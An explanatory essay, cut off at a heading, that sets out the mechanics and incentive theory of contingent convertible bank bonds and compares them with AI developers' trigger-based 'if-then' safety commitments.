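# Trigger-based safety commitments by AI developers and the lesson of contingent convertible bonds

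## What are bonds that convert on a trigger, and why compare AI safety promises with them?

A contingent convertible bond, or CoCo, is bank debt that converts to shares or is written off when a stated measure of the bank's health falls to a stated level. Banks have sold CoCos since 2009. They are attractive because the contract already provides for a rescue when trouble starts. In 2023, developers of advanced AI began to publish similar safety promises, which take effect when a model reaches a stated capability and require little beyond testing until then. The main reason to compare the two is that economists have developed the theory of the bonds in far more detail than anyone has developed the theory of the promises.

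### Equity, debt and the capital ratio

A bank pays for its assets, mostly loans and securities, partly with money from depositors and bondholders, to whom it owes fixed sums whatever happens. The rest belongs to the shareholders. This is the bank's equity, which equals its assets minus its debts.

A bank with assets of 100 and debts of 92 has equity of 8. If loans worth 5 go bad, assets fall to 95, debts stay at 92, and equity drops to 3. The shareholders have lost more than 60 percent of their stake, while the lenders have lost nothing. If the bank loses another 4, it will owe more than it owns.

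The capital ratio is this cushion as a share of assets. It was 8 percent before the loss and a little over 3 percent after it. Regulators usually weight the assets by risk first, so cash adds nothing to the total and a risky loan counts at or near its full value. Under Basel III, the international rules that supervisors agreed after the 2008 financial crisis, a bank must hold common equity of at least 4.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets.

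A bank short of capital could in principle sell new shares. In a crisis it seldom finds buyers because, as Halperin (2011) points out in *CoCo Rising*, much of the new shareholders' money would go to covering existing lenders' claims. The government may then end up supplying the capital. When a CoCo converts, it creates equity without needing a buyer, because cancelling a debt of 4 raises assets minus debts by 4.

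### The trigger, the conversion and the loss

A contingent convertible bond (CoCo) pays interest like any other bond until something goes wrong. According to *CoCos*, a primer from the Bank for International Settlements (Avdjiev, Kartasheva and Bogdanova, 2013), it differs from other bonds in having a trigger and a mechanism that the trigger sets off. The terms of that mechanism also determine who bears the loss.

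Most CoCos have an accounting trigger, which converts them when the bank's reported equity falls below a fixed percentage of its risk-weighted assets. Basel III sets 5.125 percent as the lowest trigger at which a CoCo can count as Additional Tier 1 capital, the class that ranks just behind common shares. By 2013 many banks were choosing that figure, because investors want more interest for a higher trigger. Accounting triggers react late because banks calculate the ratio only at intervals and with their own risk models. According to Avdjiev and colleagues, if Citibank had had CoCos in 2008, even those with a high accounting trigger would not have converted before the government put in capital. Citibank's reported ratios were still comfortably above the requirements when the stock market valued the whole bank at 1 percent of its risk-weighted assets.

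A trigger can instead depend on the share price, which moves immediately and gives managers less room to make the figures look better than they are. But an investor who would receive shares on conversion can sometimes gain by selling the stock short to push its price down to the trigger.

The contract can also leave the decision to the regulator, who orders conversion if it judges that the bank would otherwise fail. This addresses the problem of slow or unreliable accounts, but investors have to guess when the regulator will act. Basel III requires such a clause in every type of capital instrument that CoCos can qualify as, so many CoCos have both an accounting trigger and a regulator's trigger, and either is enough to cause conversion.

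Some proposals require two conditions to be met before the bonds convert. Halperin describes one from the Squam Lake Group, a group of fifteen academics, in which the bank must breach its ratio and regulators must have declared a crisis across the financial system. Robert McDonald's version uses only market prices. In his example, a bank's shares and an index of financial firms both start at 100, and the bonds convert if the shares fall below 50 while the index is below 90. Under both designs, whether one bank's bonds convert depends partly on the condition of other banks. Mark Flannery, the finance professor whose proposals did most to start the field, objected that under the Squam Lake design a large bank might fail before regulators declared a crisis, and so cause the crisis.

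When the bond converts, the bondholder either receives shares or takes a write-down, in which the bank cancels some or all of the debt without giving shares in return. The terms of write-downs vary. The Dutch bank Rabobank issued a CoCo in March 2010 whose holders would lose 75 percent of face value and get the other 25 percent in cash. Critics pointed out that the bank would have to find this cash while in distress.

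When a bond converts into shares, the conversion price determines how the loss is split between bondholders and existing shareholders. If it is the market price on the day of conversion, it will probably be very low, so bondholders will receive many shares and the existing shareholders' stake will shrink. The risk of this dilution gives shareholders a reason to avoid the trigger. A price fixed in advance in the contract, often the share price when the bond was issued, limits the dilution and leaves more of the loss with bondholders. In a full write-down, the debt is cancelled and the existing shareholders keep the whole company. Bondholders can then lose money before shareholders do, which reverses the usual order.

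### A bank with 10 of ordinary debt and 4 of CoCos

Feinstein and Hurd (2022), in *Contingent Convertible Obligations and Financial Stability*, work through a single bank that makes the mechanics easy to follow. It owes 10 in ordinary debt and 4 in CoCos. The trigger compares equity with debt rather than with assets: conversion begins when equity falls to one tenth of debt, which is the same as one eleventh of assets, or about 9 percent. The CoCos in this example convert gradually, and only as much of them as it takes to hold equity at one tenth of the debt that remains. (Most real ones convert all at once.)

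While the bank's assets, *A*, are above 15.4, its debt is 14 and its equity is *A* − 14. Conversion starts when *A* falls to 15.4, because equity is then 1.4, one tenth of the debt. As *A* falls further, conversion keeps debt at ten times equity, so equity is *A*/11 and debt is 10*A*/11. Conversion is complete when *A* reaches 11 and debt has fallen to 10. After that, equity is *A* − 10, and the bank fails when *A* falls below 10.

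| Assets | CoCos left | Total debt | Equity | The same bank with 14 of ordinary debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 14 | 6 | equity of 6 |
| 15.4 | 4 | 14 | 1.4 | equity of 1.4 |
| 14.3 | 3 | 13 | 1.3 | equity of 0.3 |
| 13.2 | 2 | 12 | 1.2 | failed |
| 11 | 0 | 10 | 1 | failed |
| 10.5 | 0 | 10 | 0.5 | failed |
| below 10 | 0 | 10 | failed | failed |

With 14 of ordinary debt, the bank fails once its assets drop below 14. Contingent convertible bonds (CoCos) let it survive a further loss of 4. When assets fall by 4.4, from 15.4 to 11, equity falls only from 1.4 to 1, because the bank's debts shrink too.

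The table does not show who owns the equity. Feinstein and Hurd use a conversion factor *q*, so that the holder receives new shares worth *q* for each 1 of debt that converts. During conversion, the original owners' fraction of the company is (*A*/15.4) raised to the power *q*/0.1. Suppose assets are 13.2, so that half the CoCos have converted. The original owners then hold about 21 percent of the shares with *q* = 1, about 46 percent with *q* = 0.5, and all of them with *q* = 0, which is equivalent to a write-down. The bank's total equity is 1.2 in every case. In this one-bank setting, at least, *q* therefore does not affect the bank's survival, only how the loss is divided between the two groups of investors.

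The CoCo holders do worse than the bank's ordinary creditors whenever assets are below 15.4. Much of the benefit of converting comes from avoiding bankruptcy, which Feinstein and Hurd assume destroys half of a failed bank's assets. With assets of 13.2, the comparison bank would fail and have 6.6 left to meet claims of 14, so its ordinary creditors would recover 47 percent. On the same formulas, a CoCo holder with *q* = 1 would still be owed 2 and would hold shares worth about 0.94, together some 74 percent of the original 4.

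### From Merton to Lloyds

The economist Robert Merton started from that cost when he proposed "no-fault default" in 1990 and 1992. He saw no reason why default in itself should destroy value. Merton and Thakor (2021), in *No-fault Default, Chapter 11 Bankruptcy, and Financial Institutions*, restate the idea and cite estimates that American bankruptcies, or the distress around them, consume between 10 and 30 percent of a firm's value. In their example, a holding company owns an operating company and has issued a bond promising, say, 100. If the operating company is worth 120 when the bond falls due, the shareholders pay the 100 and keep the company. If it is worth 70, they hand it over to the bondholders without going to court, and it keeps trading under its new owners.

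A CoCo makes this transfer happen earlier. In Merton's model, bondholders take over if the company is worth less than the promised payment when the bond comes due. A CoCo is meant to convert while the bank still has some equity left.

Flannery brought the idea to banks. In a 2002 paper, Flannery found it puzzling that firms made no arrangements to rebuild their equity after large losses, and blamed supervisors' readiness to support big banks for weakening the discipline investors would otherwise impose. Halperin retells an example from Flannery's 2009 version. A bank has assets of $1,000, deposits of $900, convertible debt of $50, and ten shares worth $5 each. A $30 loss cuts its equity to $20, about 2 percent of assets, and its share price to $2. The contract requires equity of 5 percent of assets, so $28.50 of the debt converts at the current share price. The bondholders receive 14.25 shares,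 nearly 60 percent of the company. At that moment they have lost nothing, and the old shareholders have borne the whole $30 loss.

Flannery wanted a trigger based on market value because he feared that managers would manipulate an accounting figure and delay conversion until it was too late. Pennacchi and Tchistyi (2015) write in *A Reexamination of Contingent Convertibles with Stock Price Triggers* that the early proposals generally relied on the share price. In practice, however, the bonds used accounting triggers from the beginning.

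VoxEU's *The future for CoCos* dates the first issues to November 2009, when Lloyds, a large British bank, offered to swap its existing securities for "Enhanced Capital Notes". Lloyds Banking Group's *Exchange Offer* (2009) made the notes convert automatically into ordinary shares if the group's published core tier 1 ratio, an accounting measure, fell below 5 percent. It tied the conversion price to the share price in mid-November 2009 rather than on the day of conversion, so existing shareholders would be diluted less than under Flannery's scheme.

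Lloyds was raising capital as an alternative to joining a government scheme to insure its assets. Investors had reason to exchange their old securities for the new notes because the European Commission intended to stop Lloyds from making discretionary payments on the old securities for two years, and payments on the notes were not discretionary. The notes also paid more. For example, one set of preference shares with a 6.0884 percent dividend became notes paying 7.5884 percent. According to Lloyds Banking Group's *Non US Exchange Offer Results* (2009), investors offered £12.51 billion of old securities, and the bank was to issue £6.99 billion of the notes, most of them on 1 December. Demand on that scale is weak evidence of how investors would value a CoCo by itself, because these investors were escaping a planned halt in payments.

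### Promises that take effect on a trigger

An if-then commitment is a promise about AI models with the same conditional form. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, defined it in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If the mitigations are not ready, the developer delays release or pauses development until they are.

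In Karnofsky's main example, the trigger is a model that could advise someone with no relevant expertise well enough to give them a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. This person has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to work with. The developer may offer such a model only in ways that would reliably defeat a determined attempt to get the advice. It must also guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so closely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can do neither should not release the model or even store it.

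Nobody can test conclusively whether a model has reached this point, because that would mean letting novices build weapons. Developers instead use easier tests, such as questions in biology and chemistry, and infer from a poor score that the model is still some way from the trigger. Karnofsky suggests leaving a margin and acting when the tests show a model getting close. A CoCo that converts at 15.4 rather than 14 has the same kind of margin. The tests also stand in for what matters, as reported capital did at Citibank.

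Developers use the term themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in February 2026 that it had built its original safety policy on "conditional, or if-then, commitments".

AI safety promises closely resemble CoCos in some ways. The trigger is a model's capability instead of a bank's capital ratio, and conversion corresponds to a dormant duty taking effect. The developer then bears delays and security spending, much as a bank's owners bear dilution. The analogy is weaker on enforcement, because a CoCo is a contract whose terms bondholders can insist on, while a developer that has made a voluntary promise largely judges for itself whether the promise has come due. The incentives also differ, since a bank reaches its trigger by losing money, whereas a developer reaches it by building a valuable new model, which is when it would gain most from ignoring the promise.

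What happens at one bank or AI developer can affect others. Banks lend to one another and may hold one another's CoCos, so a conversion at one can cause losses at another. AI developers affect one another mainly through competition and example. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a 2026 commentary from an AI governance research organisation, counts eleven companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and raises the concern that others will use Anthropic's later revision as an excuse to weaken theirs. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer allows for an "escape clause", under which a developer may drop its commitments if a rival that does not share them is close to building more capable models.

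Committing in advance to a response that would hurt the firm is supposed to make it careful well before the trigger is near. This reasoning is simplest when a firm's fate depends on its own conduct. But a careless bank may cause a careful bank's bonds to convert, and a rival's decision may change what a careful AI developer's promise requires, or what the developer is still willing to do. The question is how much the commitment still encourages care when other firms can affect the outcome.

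## How does the threat of conversion discipline a bank in advance?

Shareholders can lose much of their stake in a bank when a CoCo converts, so they have a reason to keep the bank away from the trigger. They elect the board, and boards often pay senior managers partly in shares, so managers should want the same thing. Economists call this effect ex-ante (advance) discipline. When it works, the bank stays healthy enough that the bond never converts.

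A bank can avoid the trigger by taking less risk, for example by lending to sounder borrowers, or by building up equity early, by selling new shares or paying smaller dividends. Owners tend to put off selling new shares after a loss, but if a CoCo's conversion would dilute them heavily, selling some now may cost them less than a conversion later.

Calomiris and Herring (2011), in *Why and How to Design a Contingent Convertible Debt Requirement*, built a regulatory proposal on this calculation. They argue that a well-designed CoCo would push a bank to raise capital promptly after large losses, while it can still find buyers for its shares. Their bonds would convert well before insolvency and dilute the owners. They would keep the usual minimum equity ratio alongside the CoCo requirement. Regulators would have to make such bonds compulsory because owners have little reason to issue them. Most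 of the benefit goes to the bank's other lenders, as Avdjiev, Bogdanova and colleagues (2017) point out in *CoCo issuance and bank fragility*.

The threat of dilution could also encourage the manipulation of accounts that Flannery feared, as Avdjiev and colleagues warn.

### How much the owners lose

The size of the penalty depends on the terms of conversion, above all on *q*, the value of new shares given for each 1 of debt converted. Consider the bank with 10 of ordinary debt and 4 of CoCos, whose original owners held a stake worth 1.4 when conversion began. By Feinstein and Hurd's formula, their share of the bank once all the CoCos have converted is (11/15.4) raised to the power *q*/0.1.

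| Terms | Owners' share at full conversion | Value of their stake when assets are 11 | Owners' loss per 1 of assets lost, just below the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0 (write-down) | 100% | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| *q* = 0.5 | about 19% | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| *q* = 1 | about 3.5% | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| 14 of ordinary debt, no CoCos | bank has failed | 0 | 1.00 |

Despite the fall from 100 to 3.5 percent, the last column shows that none of the three sets of terms in this example leaves the owners worse off than 14 of ordinary debt would. With *q* = 1, the new shares are worth exactly as much as the debt they replace, so the first conversions take nothing extra from the owners. They lose 1 for every 1 that the assets lose, just as they would with ordinary debt. With a lower *q* they lose less, because the CoCo holders absorb the rest.

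Conversion itself would cost the owners money only if the contract gave CoCo holders shares worth more than the debt they give up. With *q* = 2, the owners would lose about 1.9 for each 1 of assets the bank loses just below the trigger. Feinstein and Hurd rule out values of *q* above 1, because near the trigger the CoCo holders would then gain as the bank weakened, and might speculate on its decline.

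### Why a write-down can reward a gamble

Most real CoCos convert all at once, which makes the effect of a write-down much stronger. Suppose the same bank has assets of 15.5 and equity of 1.5, and its contract now cancels all 4 of the CoCos as soon as assets fall below 15.4. The managers consider a coin-toss bet that would either add 0.5 to assets or subtract 0.5.

If the owners win the bet, assets rise to 16 and the owners have 2. If they lose, assets fall to 15, the trigger cancels 4 of debt, and the owners have 15 − 10 = 5. The owners gain either way, but they gain much more by losing, because the CoCo holders then lose all 4.

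Conversion into shares removes this temptation only if the bondholders get enough of them. If the bank loses the bet, its equity is 5 with conversion and 1 without it. If the bondholders receive 80 percent of the shares, the owners keep 1, the same as if the bond had not converted. If the bondholders receive 90 percent, the owners keep 0.5. The bet then gives the owners either 2 or 0.5, an average of 1.25, so they do better to refuse it and keep their 1.5. But if the bondholders receive only half the shares, the owners have 2 after winning and 2.5 after losing, both more than the 1.5 they would have by refusing.

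Avdjiev and colleagues derive the same break-even point in general form. Conversion hurts the owners when the fraction of the company that bondholders receive exceeds the face value of the CoCos divided by equity after conversion. They apply this to a bet that earns nothing on average but pushes the bank below its trigger in a crisis. Owners are less willing to take the bet if conversion would dilute them enough, and more willing if the CoCos would be written down instead.

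The first CoCos on the market may have encouraged risk-taking rather than discouraged it. Lloyds had fixed its conversion price in advance, so bondholders would probably receive shares worth less than the debt they gave up. Tobias Berg and Christoph Kaserer's 2015 paper *Does contingent capital induce excessive risk-taking?* valued these notes with option-pricing methods and, according to Avdjiev and colleagues, found that the notes gave the bank's owners perverse incentives to take risk.

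### Where the theories disagree

In most models, heavy dilution discourages risk. Hilscher and Raviv (2012), in *Bank stability and market discipline*, treat a bank's liabilities as sets of barrier options, which are contracts that start or stop paying when the price of an asset crosses a set level. Here the asset is everything the bank owns, and one of the levels is the trigger. Shareholders usually like risk because they keep the gains and can leave part of a large loss to the lenders. But riskier assets also make conversion more likely, which costs shareholders money if the terms dilute them. A high enough conversion ratio can offset the appeal of risk. Hilscher and Raviv also find that a bank with CoCos is less likely to default than one with ordinary subordinated debt, which is repaid after other debt.

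Avdjiev and colleagues cite Stephanie Chan and Sweder van Wijnbergen's *Coco Design, Risk Shifting and Financial Fragility* (2016) for the prediction that CoCos with a high conversion ratio reduce risk-taking, while write-down CoCos increase it. Le Quang reviews two further models in *Mind the Conversion Risk* (2019). Himmelberg and Tsyplakov found that managers keep capital ratios higher when conversion would dilute shareholders. Koziol and Lawrenz found that CoCos distort risk-taking and advised great caution in using them.

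*Convertible bonds and bank risk-taking* (Martynova and Perotti, 2018) reaches almost the opposite conclusion about dilution. In its model, a bank chooses how much risk to take, and the bonds convert when its debt is high relative to its assets. Conversion reduces the debt, so the owners have more of their own money at stake and less reason to gamble. Dilution weakens this effect, because owners left with a small share of the company have little to protect. Martynova and Perotti therefore prefer a write-down. In the 10-and-4 bank with assets of 11, the owners would have a stake of 1 to protect after a write-down, compared with 0.03 with *q* = 1.

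Much of this disagreement seems to be about timing. Martynova and Perotti's main effect comes from the bank having less debt after conversion, whereas the coin-toss bet concerns a bank that has not yet reached its trigger. A write-down may have both effects, making owners reckless as the bank approaches the trigger and more careful afterward. The period before conversion matters more for advance discipline, and the case for dilution looks stronger to me in that period than the case for write-downs.

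Every argument in this debate depends on the trigger working. Martynova and Perotti find that the reduction in risk depends heavily on how accurately the trigger reflects the bank's condition. They also find that plain equity restrains risk more than CoCos do, because it absorbs losses in every state, not only after a trigger. Chen, Glasserman and colleagues find generally good incentives as long as the trigger is not too low. But they warn that if a bank issues CoCos and then borrows heavily, the extra debt can lead its owners to let it default before the bonds convert, in which case the threat of conversion does not deter them. Share-price triggers may add a further difficulty. Sundaresan and Wang (2015) argue in *On the Design of Contingent Capital with a Market Trigger* that such triggers give a single well-defined price only if conversion carries no penalty.

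### The terms banks choose

Basel III accepts write-downs and conversion into shares on equal terms, so banks can largely choose between them. Between 2009 and 2015 they issued $283 billion of write-down CoCos and $220 billion of CoCos that convert into shares, according to Avdjiev and colleagues. About three quarters of the write-down bonds cancel the whole debt permanently. Investors as well as owners contributed to the preference for write-downs, because many bond funds have rules against holding securities that might turn into shares.

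*A Pecking Order in Contingent Convertible Bond (CoCo) Financing* (Allen, Golfari and Won, 2025) uses data from 27 countries to measure how much each bond would dilute existing shareholders. Banks generally preferred bonds that would not dilute them. They turned to dilutive ones when economic uncertainty was high, which Allen and colleagues interpret as a way to reassure investors that the bank will not gamble. Share prices fell abnormally when banks announced dilutive CoCos but not when they announced the others. Shareholders therefore seem to regard dilution as a cost, as the theory requires.

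### What happens to the cost of insuring a bank's debt

Avdjiev, Bogdanova and colleagues (2020), in the published version of the 2017 study, ran the largest test of how investors respond. They examined 731 CoCo issues worth $521 billion, from January 2009 to December 2015. Their main test used credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. The buyer pays a yearly premium, called the spread, measured in basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the sum insured. A lower spread means that investors see less risk of default or expect to lose less from one.

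Avdjiev and colleagues had usable spreads for 136 issues by banks in advanced economies. They estimated how each bank's spread normally moved with an index of bank spreads in its region, using 200 trading days and leaving out the 40 around the issue. For the eleven trading days ending on the issue date, they then added up the movements that the index did not explain. They started before the issue because news of a coming CoCo reaches potential buyers gradually.

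| Type of CoCo | Issues | Average change in spread (basis points) | Average weighted by size of issue | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 136 | −2.66 | −4.81 | yes, at 1% |
| Converts into shares | 49 | −4.97 | −8.37 | yes, at 1% |
| Write-down | 87 | −1.35 | −2.40 | no |
| Has an accounting trigger | 83 | −3.25 | −4.80 | yes, at 5% |
| Regulator's trigger only | 50 | −1.08 | −2.14 | no |
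| Converts into shares and has an accounting trigger | 30 | −6.15 | −8.26 | yes, at 5% |

These effects are small in dollar terms. Avdjiev and colleagues calculate that a fall of 5 basis points saves a bank about $5 million a year on each $10 billion of debt.

The difference between share-converting and write-down bonds appears to match the dilution theory's prediction, but the evidence for it is weaker than the table suggests, because one significant result and one insignificant result do not add up to a significant difference. Avdjiev and colleagues also ran a regression that allowed for the bank's size, capital and leverage and for the size of the issue. The spread fell by 3.87 basis points less for write-down bonds, but the t-statistic was only 1.34, where researchers usually look for about 2, so the gap could easily be chance.

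The explanation also changed between versions of the study. In 2017, Avdjiev and colleagues attributed the gap mainly to incentives, because dilution discourages shareholders from taking risks while a write-down rewards them for it. In the published version they emphasise signalling. If a bank knows it is unlikely to reach its trigger, its shareholders expect to lose little by promising bondholders a large part of the company. Shareholders of a bank that expects trouble would expect to lose much more. Investors who see generous terms therefore infer that the bank is sound. The signalling model fixes each bank's risk from the start, so it produces the observed pattern without any bank becoming more careful.

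Share prices barely moved across all CoCo issues taken together. For write-down CoCos with triggers above 5.125 percent, Avdjiev and colleagues found an average rise of almost 4 percent. This fits the idea that shareholders gain when bondholders take losses first, but there were only 13 such issues.

### Investors' beliefs and banks' behaviour

The spread would probably fall even if managers changed nothing, because a CoCo adds a layer of debt that takes losses before ordinary lenders do. In the 10-and-4 bank, ordinary creditors are safe until assets fall below 10, however recklessly the managers behave. The spread reflects this protection together with investors' beliefs about incentives and anything they learned from the CoCo being issued. None of the CoCos in the sample came close to converting during the period, so investors had no experience of conversion to judge by.

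Studies of banks' accounts measure behaviour more directly, and their results are less encouraging. Fatouh, Neamtu and van Wijnbergen, in *Risk-Taking, Competition and Uncertainty*, find that issuing CoCos strongly increases risk-taking, and that the increase is larger when the terms dilute owners less. Fatouh and Neamțu, in *CoCo bonds and the risk appetite of banks*, explain that the effect depends on who gains from conversion and by how much.

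Ludolph (2022), in *The adverse effect of contingent convertible bonds on bank stability*, followed European banks for three years after they issued CoCos of the Additional Tier 1 class. The banks ended up closer to insolvency than they would otherwise have been, because their earnings varied more. The results suggest that issuers kept getting safer, but more slowly. Some of the change may have been in the bookkeeping, since the sums that issuers set aside for bad loans also varied more, a sign that managers were actively adjusting reported earnings. That makes it hard to tell how much riskier the underlying lending became.

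Banks choose whether to issue CoCos, which complicates any comparison of issuers with other banks. Avdjiev and colleagues find that banks with an extra percentage point of Tier 1 capital (common equity plus Additional Tier 1) tended to make their first issue about 3.8 months sooner. Goncharenko, Ongena and Rauf find that riskier and weaker banks tend to issue equity instead. A simple comparison could therefore make CoCos look safer than they are. Fatouh and colleagues tested for such selection and rejected it in their data, but the mix of issuers keeps changing. Choi, Gerszten and Zhang (2025), writing after the collapse of Credit Suisse, note that newer issuers appear less liquid on average and more concentrated in Europe.

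The most useful evidence on advance discipline comes from comparing CoCos that dilute owners by different amounts. Fatouh and colleagues find that less dilution is associated with more risk, as the theory predicts. They also find that issuing CoCos raises risk overall, which suggests that the bonds banks sell often carry too small a penalty to make owners careful.

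## Why can a trigger fail to give one clear answer?

Dilution can deter a bank's owners only if they know what will cause it. A share-price trigger reacts quickly, but it is circular because conversion depends on the share price, and the price depends on whether investors expect conversion, which cancels debt and adds shares. Depending on the contract's terms, there can be one, two, or no share prices consistent with the trigger.

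### One share, one new share and a trigger of 8

Balter, Schweizer and Vera (2020), in *Contingent Capital with Stock Price Triggers in Interbank Networks*, model banks that hold one another's CoCos. For a simple version with a single bank, suppose the bank has one share, and its CoCos convert into one new share if the share price is 8 or less. "Assets" here means what remains after subtracting the bank's ordinary debts. Without conversion, the share is worth the assets minus the CoCo debt. With conversion, that debt disappears and each of the two shares is worth half the assets.

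If the CoCo debt is 12 and assets are 18, investors who expect no conversion will pay 6 for a share. That price is below the trigger, so the bond should convert. But investors who expect conversion will pay 9, which is above the trigger, so the bond should not convert.

If the debt is 4 and assets are 14, two share prices are possible, because investors' expectations about conversion are self-fulfilling. If they expect no conversion, they value the share at 10 and the bond does not convert. If they expect conversion, they value the share at 7 and the bond converts.

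| CoCo debt | Assets | Price without conversion | Price with conversion | Prices that fit the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 18 | 6 | 9 | none |
| 4 | 14 | 10 | 7 | 10 and 7 |
| 8 | 17 | 9 | 8.5 | 9 |
| 8 | 15 | 7 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

If the debt is 8, there is exactly one answer whatever the assets are worth, because at the trigger the bondholder swaps a debt of 8 for a share worth 8. This makes 8 the fair threshold, the share price at which bondholders are equally well off whether or not the bond converts. In general, if the bond converts into *m* new shares, the fair threshold is the CoCo debt divided by *m*.

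When the debt is 12, the fair threshold is 12, so a trigger of 8 is too low. Conversion gives the owners a gain and raises the share price, and no price is consistent with the trigger rule if assets are above 16 but no higher than 20. When the debt is 4, the same trigger is too high. Conversion costs the owners money and lowers the share price, and two prices are consistent with the rule if assets are above 12 but no higher than 16. The second case is the awkward one for disciplining owners in advance, because that is when conversion penalises them.

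### The case against a penalty

A bank could try to avoid both problems by setting its trigger at the fair threshold. In *On the Design of Contingent Capital with Market Trigger* (2010), the working paper behind their 2015 article, Sundaresan and Wang argue that this is very hard because terms that are fair when the bond matures may be unfair earlier.

In their example, a bank has one share and owes 90 in ordinary debt and 10 in CoCos, which convert into two new shares if the share price falls to 5. At maturity these terms are fair, since two shares at 5 are worth 10. Suppose the bank's assets will be worth 80, 100 or 120 at maturity, with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter. Today the assets are worth 100 and the ordinary debt 87.50. The CoCos are worth only 5.83 if they stay unconverted today, because they may pay out less than 10. The share is then worth 100 − 87.50 − 5.83,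 or 6.67, which is above the trigger. If the CoCos convert today, three shares divide the 12.50 left after the ordinary debt, and each is worth 4.17, which is below the trigger. Both prices are therefore consistent with the trigger.

For the trigger to give only one answer, the contract would have to grant 1.166 new shares today instead of two, and a different number whenever the CoCo's value changed. Nobody can write those numbers down in advance. Sundaresan and Wang also calculate a typical five-year case in which the bank checks the trigger at each day's closing price. The shares could be worth anything from 5.86 to 6.46 percent of the bank's initial assets.

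They conclude that a share-price trigger gives a unique price only if conversion transfers no value between owners and bondholders. That condition would rule out bonds that punish the owners, including the heavily dilutive ones that Calomiris and Herring proposed.

When two prices are possible, investors also have a reason to try to push the stock toward the one that benefits them. Shareholders gain if the price stays above the trigger, and bondholders gain if it falls below. Bondholders who sell the stock short can return the borrowed shares using those they receive on conversion. Sundaresan and Wang point to a similar struggle in 1994 and 1995 over options that paid out if certain Venezuelan government bonds rose to a set price. The fund that owned the options bought the bonds to push their price up, while the investment bank that had sold the options tried to hold it down. About a fifth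 of the outstanding bonds changed hands, and their price rose 10 percent.

In *An experimental analysis of contingent capital triggering mechanisms*, Davis, Korenok and Prescott looked for these problems in a laboratory. People traded an asset for real money, and its value changed if the price crossed a trigger. Prescott (2011), in *Contingent Capital*, reports that prices strayed from the asset's underlying value whether conversion raised or lowered that value. Conversion often happened when it should not have, more than half the time for some underlying values. When conversion was heavily dilutive, most of the errors came just above the trigger. Such errors may be tolerable because the bank is already close to trouble.

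Prescott is less worried than Sundaresan and Wang about losing the penalty. In earlier work with David Marshall, he found that the best way to discourage excessive risk was to take money from a bank's owners when the bank did extremely well, because very high returns are more likely when a bank has gambled. He values CoCos mainly for the new equity they create. On that view, a fair conversion would lose little, but CoCos would do much less to discourage risk-taking in advance.

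### How a penalty and a single price can coexist

The two-price problem largely disappears if investors can trade without interruption. Glasserman and Nouri (2016), in *Market-Triggered Changes in Capital Structure*, find that several prices can fit the rule when investors trade only at separate moments, as in the examples above. In continuous trading, the share price adjusts before it reaches the trigger, which removes the extra prices.

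Suppose the assets of the bank with CoCo debt of 4 fall gradually from 20, and everyone expects conversion when they reach 14. Just before that point the share must trade at about 7, because nobody will pay 10 for a share that is about to be worth 7. But 7 is below the trigger of 8, so the bond should have converted earlier. The same reasoning rules out every conversion point below 16. Points above 16 fail too, because a converted share would be worth more than 8. At 16 a converted share is worth exactly 8, so the price can fall to the trigger and the bond can convert without a jump in the price.

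The owners still lose from conversion, since they give up a share worth 8 to cancel a debt of 4. Glasserman and Nouri's main condition for a price to exist is that conversion should hurt shareholders, which a bank can ensure by setting the trigger high enough. For the price to be unique, the share price must also be able to reach the trigger on any path investors might expect.

Pennacchi and Tchistyi (2019), in *On Equilibrium When Contingent Capital Has a Market Trigger*, independently reached the same result and found the mistake behind Sundaresan and Wang's stricter one. Sundaresan and Wang's theorem requires the CoCo to be worth the same as the shares it would become, valued at the trigger price, at every moment when it might convert. Pennacchi and Tchistyi show that the two values need to match only at the moment of conversion, and the CoCo can be worth less before then.

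Their earlier 2015 paper works through a bank with ordinary debt worth 96 and a CoCo that never falls due, whose interest payments would be worth 6 if it never converted. The bank has one existing share, and the CoCo converts into one new share when the share price falls to 8. This happens when assets fall to 112, leaving 16 after the ordinary debt to split between two shares. Conversion gives the CoCo holders a share worth 8 in place of a debt worth 6, at the owners' expense. Without the conversion clause, the share price would be 10 at that point. By Pennacchi and Tchistyi's formula, the clause already costs the owners about 1.4 when assets are 120, and the cost grows to 2 as assets fall to 112. Owners therefore lose some of their shares' value well before conversion, as advance discipline requires.

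If a CoCo has a repayment date and converts into shares worth less than its principal, which favours the owners, Pennacchi and Tchistyi agree with the earlier papers that no share price is consistent with the trigger. Shortly before repayment, the bank is in the same position as the bank with a debt of 12 and assets of 18. The large payment pulls the share price below the trigger, but conversion cancels the payment and pushes the price back above it.

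A CoCo that never falls due has no such payment, and Basel III requires Additional Tier 1 bonds to be of this kind. In the same example with a trigger of 4, which favours the owners, a unique price exists unless the volatility of the bank's assets is below 0.47 percent a year. For a complete write-down, the limit is 1.43 percent. Pennacchi and Tchistyi cite estimates of asset volatility of about 4 percent for three of the largest American banks. Share-price triggers could therefore work for many of the bonds that banks already sell, and for the more dilutive ones that would discipline owners better.

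All of this assumes that trading continues and that everyone can see what the bank's assets are worth. In a crisis, an exchange may suspend trading in a bank's shares, and the two-price problem then returns. In *Market-Triggered Contingent Capital with Incomplete Information*, Berg and Schliephake (2024) answer "Yes and no" to the question of whether the replies have solved the problem.

Berg and Schliephake offer a different solution for interrupted trading. In their model, each trader has a private and slightly inaccurate estimate of the bank's assets. Traders can no longer all settle on either price, because none of them knows exactly what the others believe. If the estimates are accurate enough, there is a single asset value below which the bond always converts and above which it never does. But this value is higher than the trigger alone would imply, and it rises with dilution. If the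 contract promises bondholders too many shares, there can again be more than one answer. Berg and Schliephake therefore warn against heavy dilution, which Glasserman and Nouri's condition favours. How much dilution is safe seems to depend on whether the bank's shares will still be trading when the trigger is near.

### Accounts and regulators

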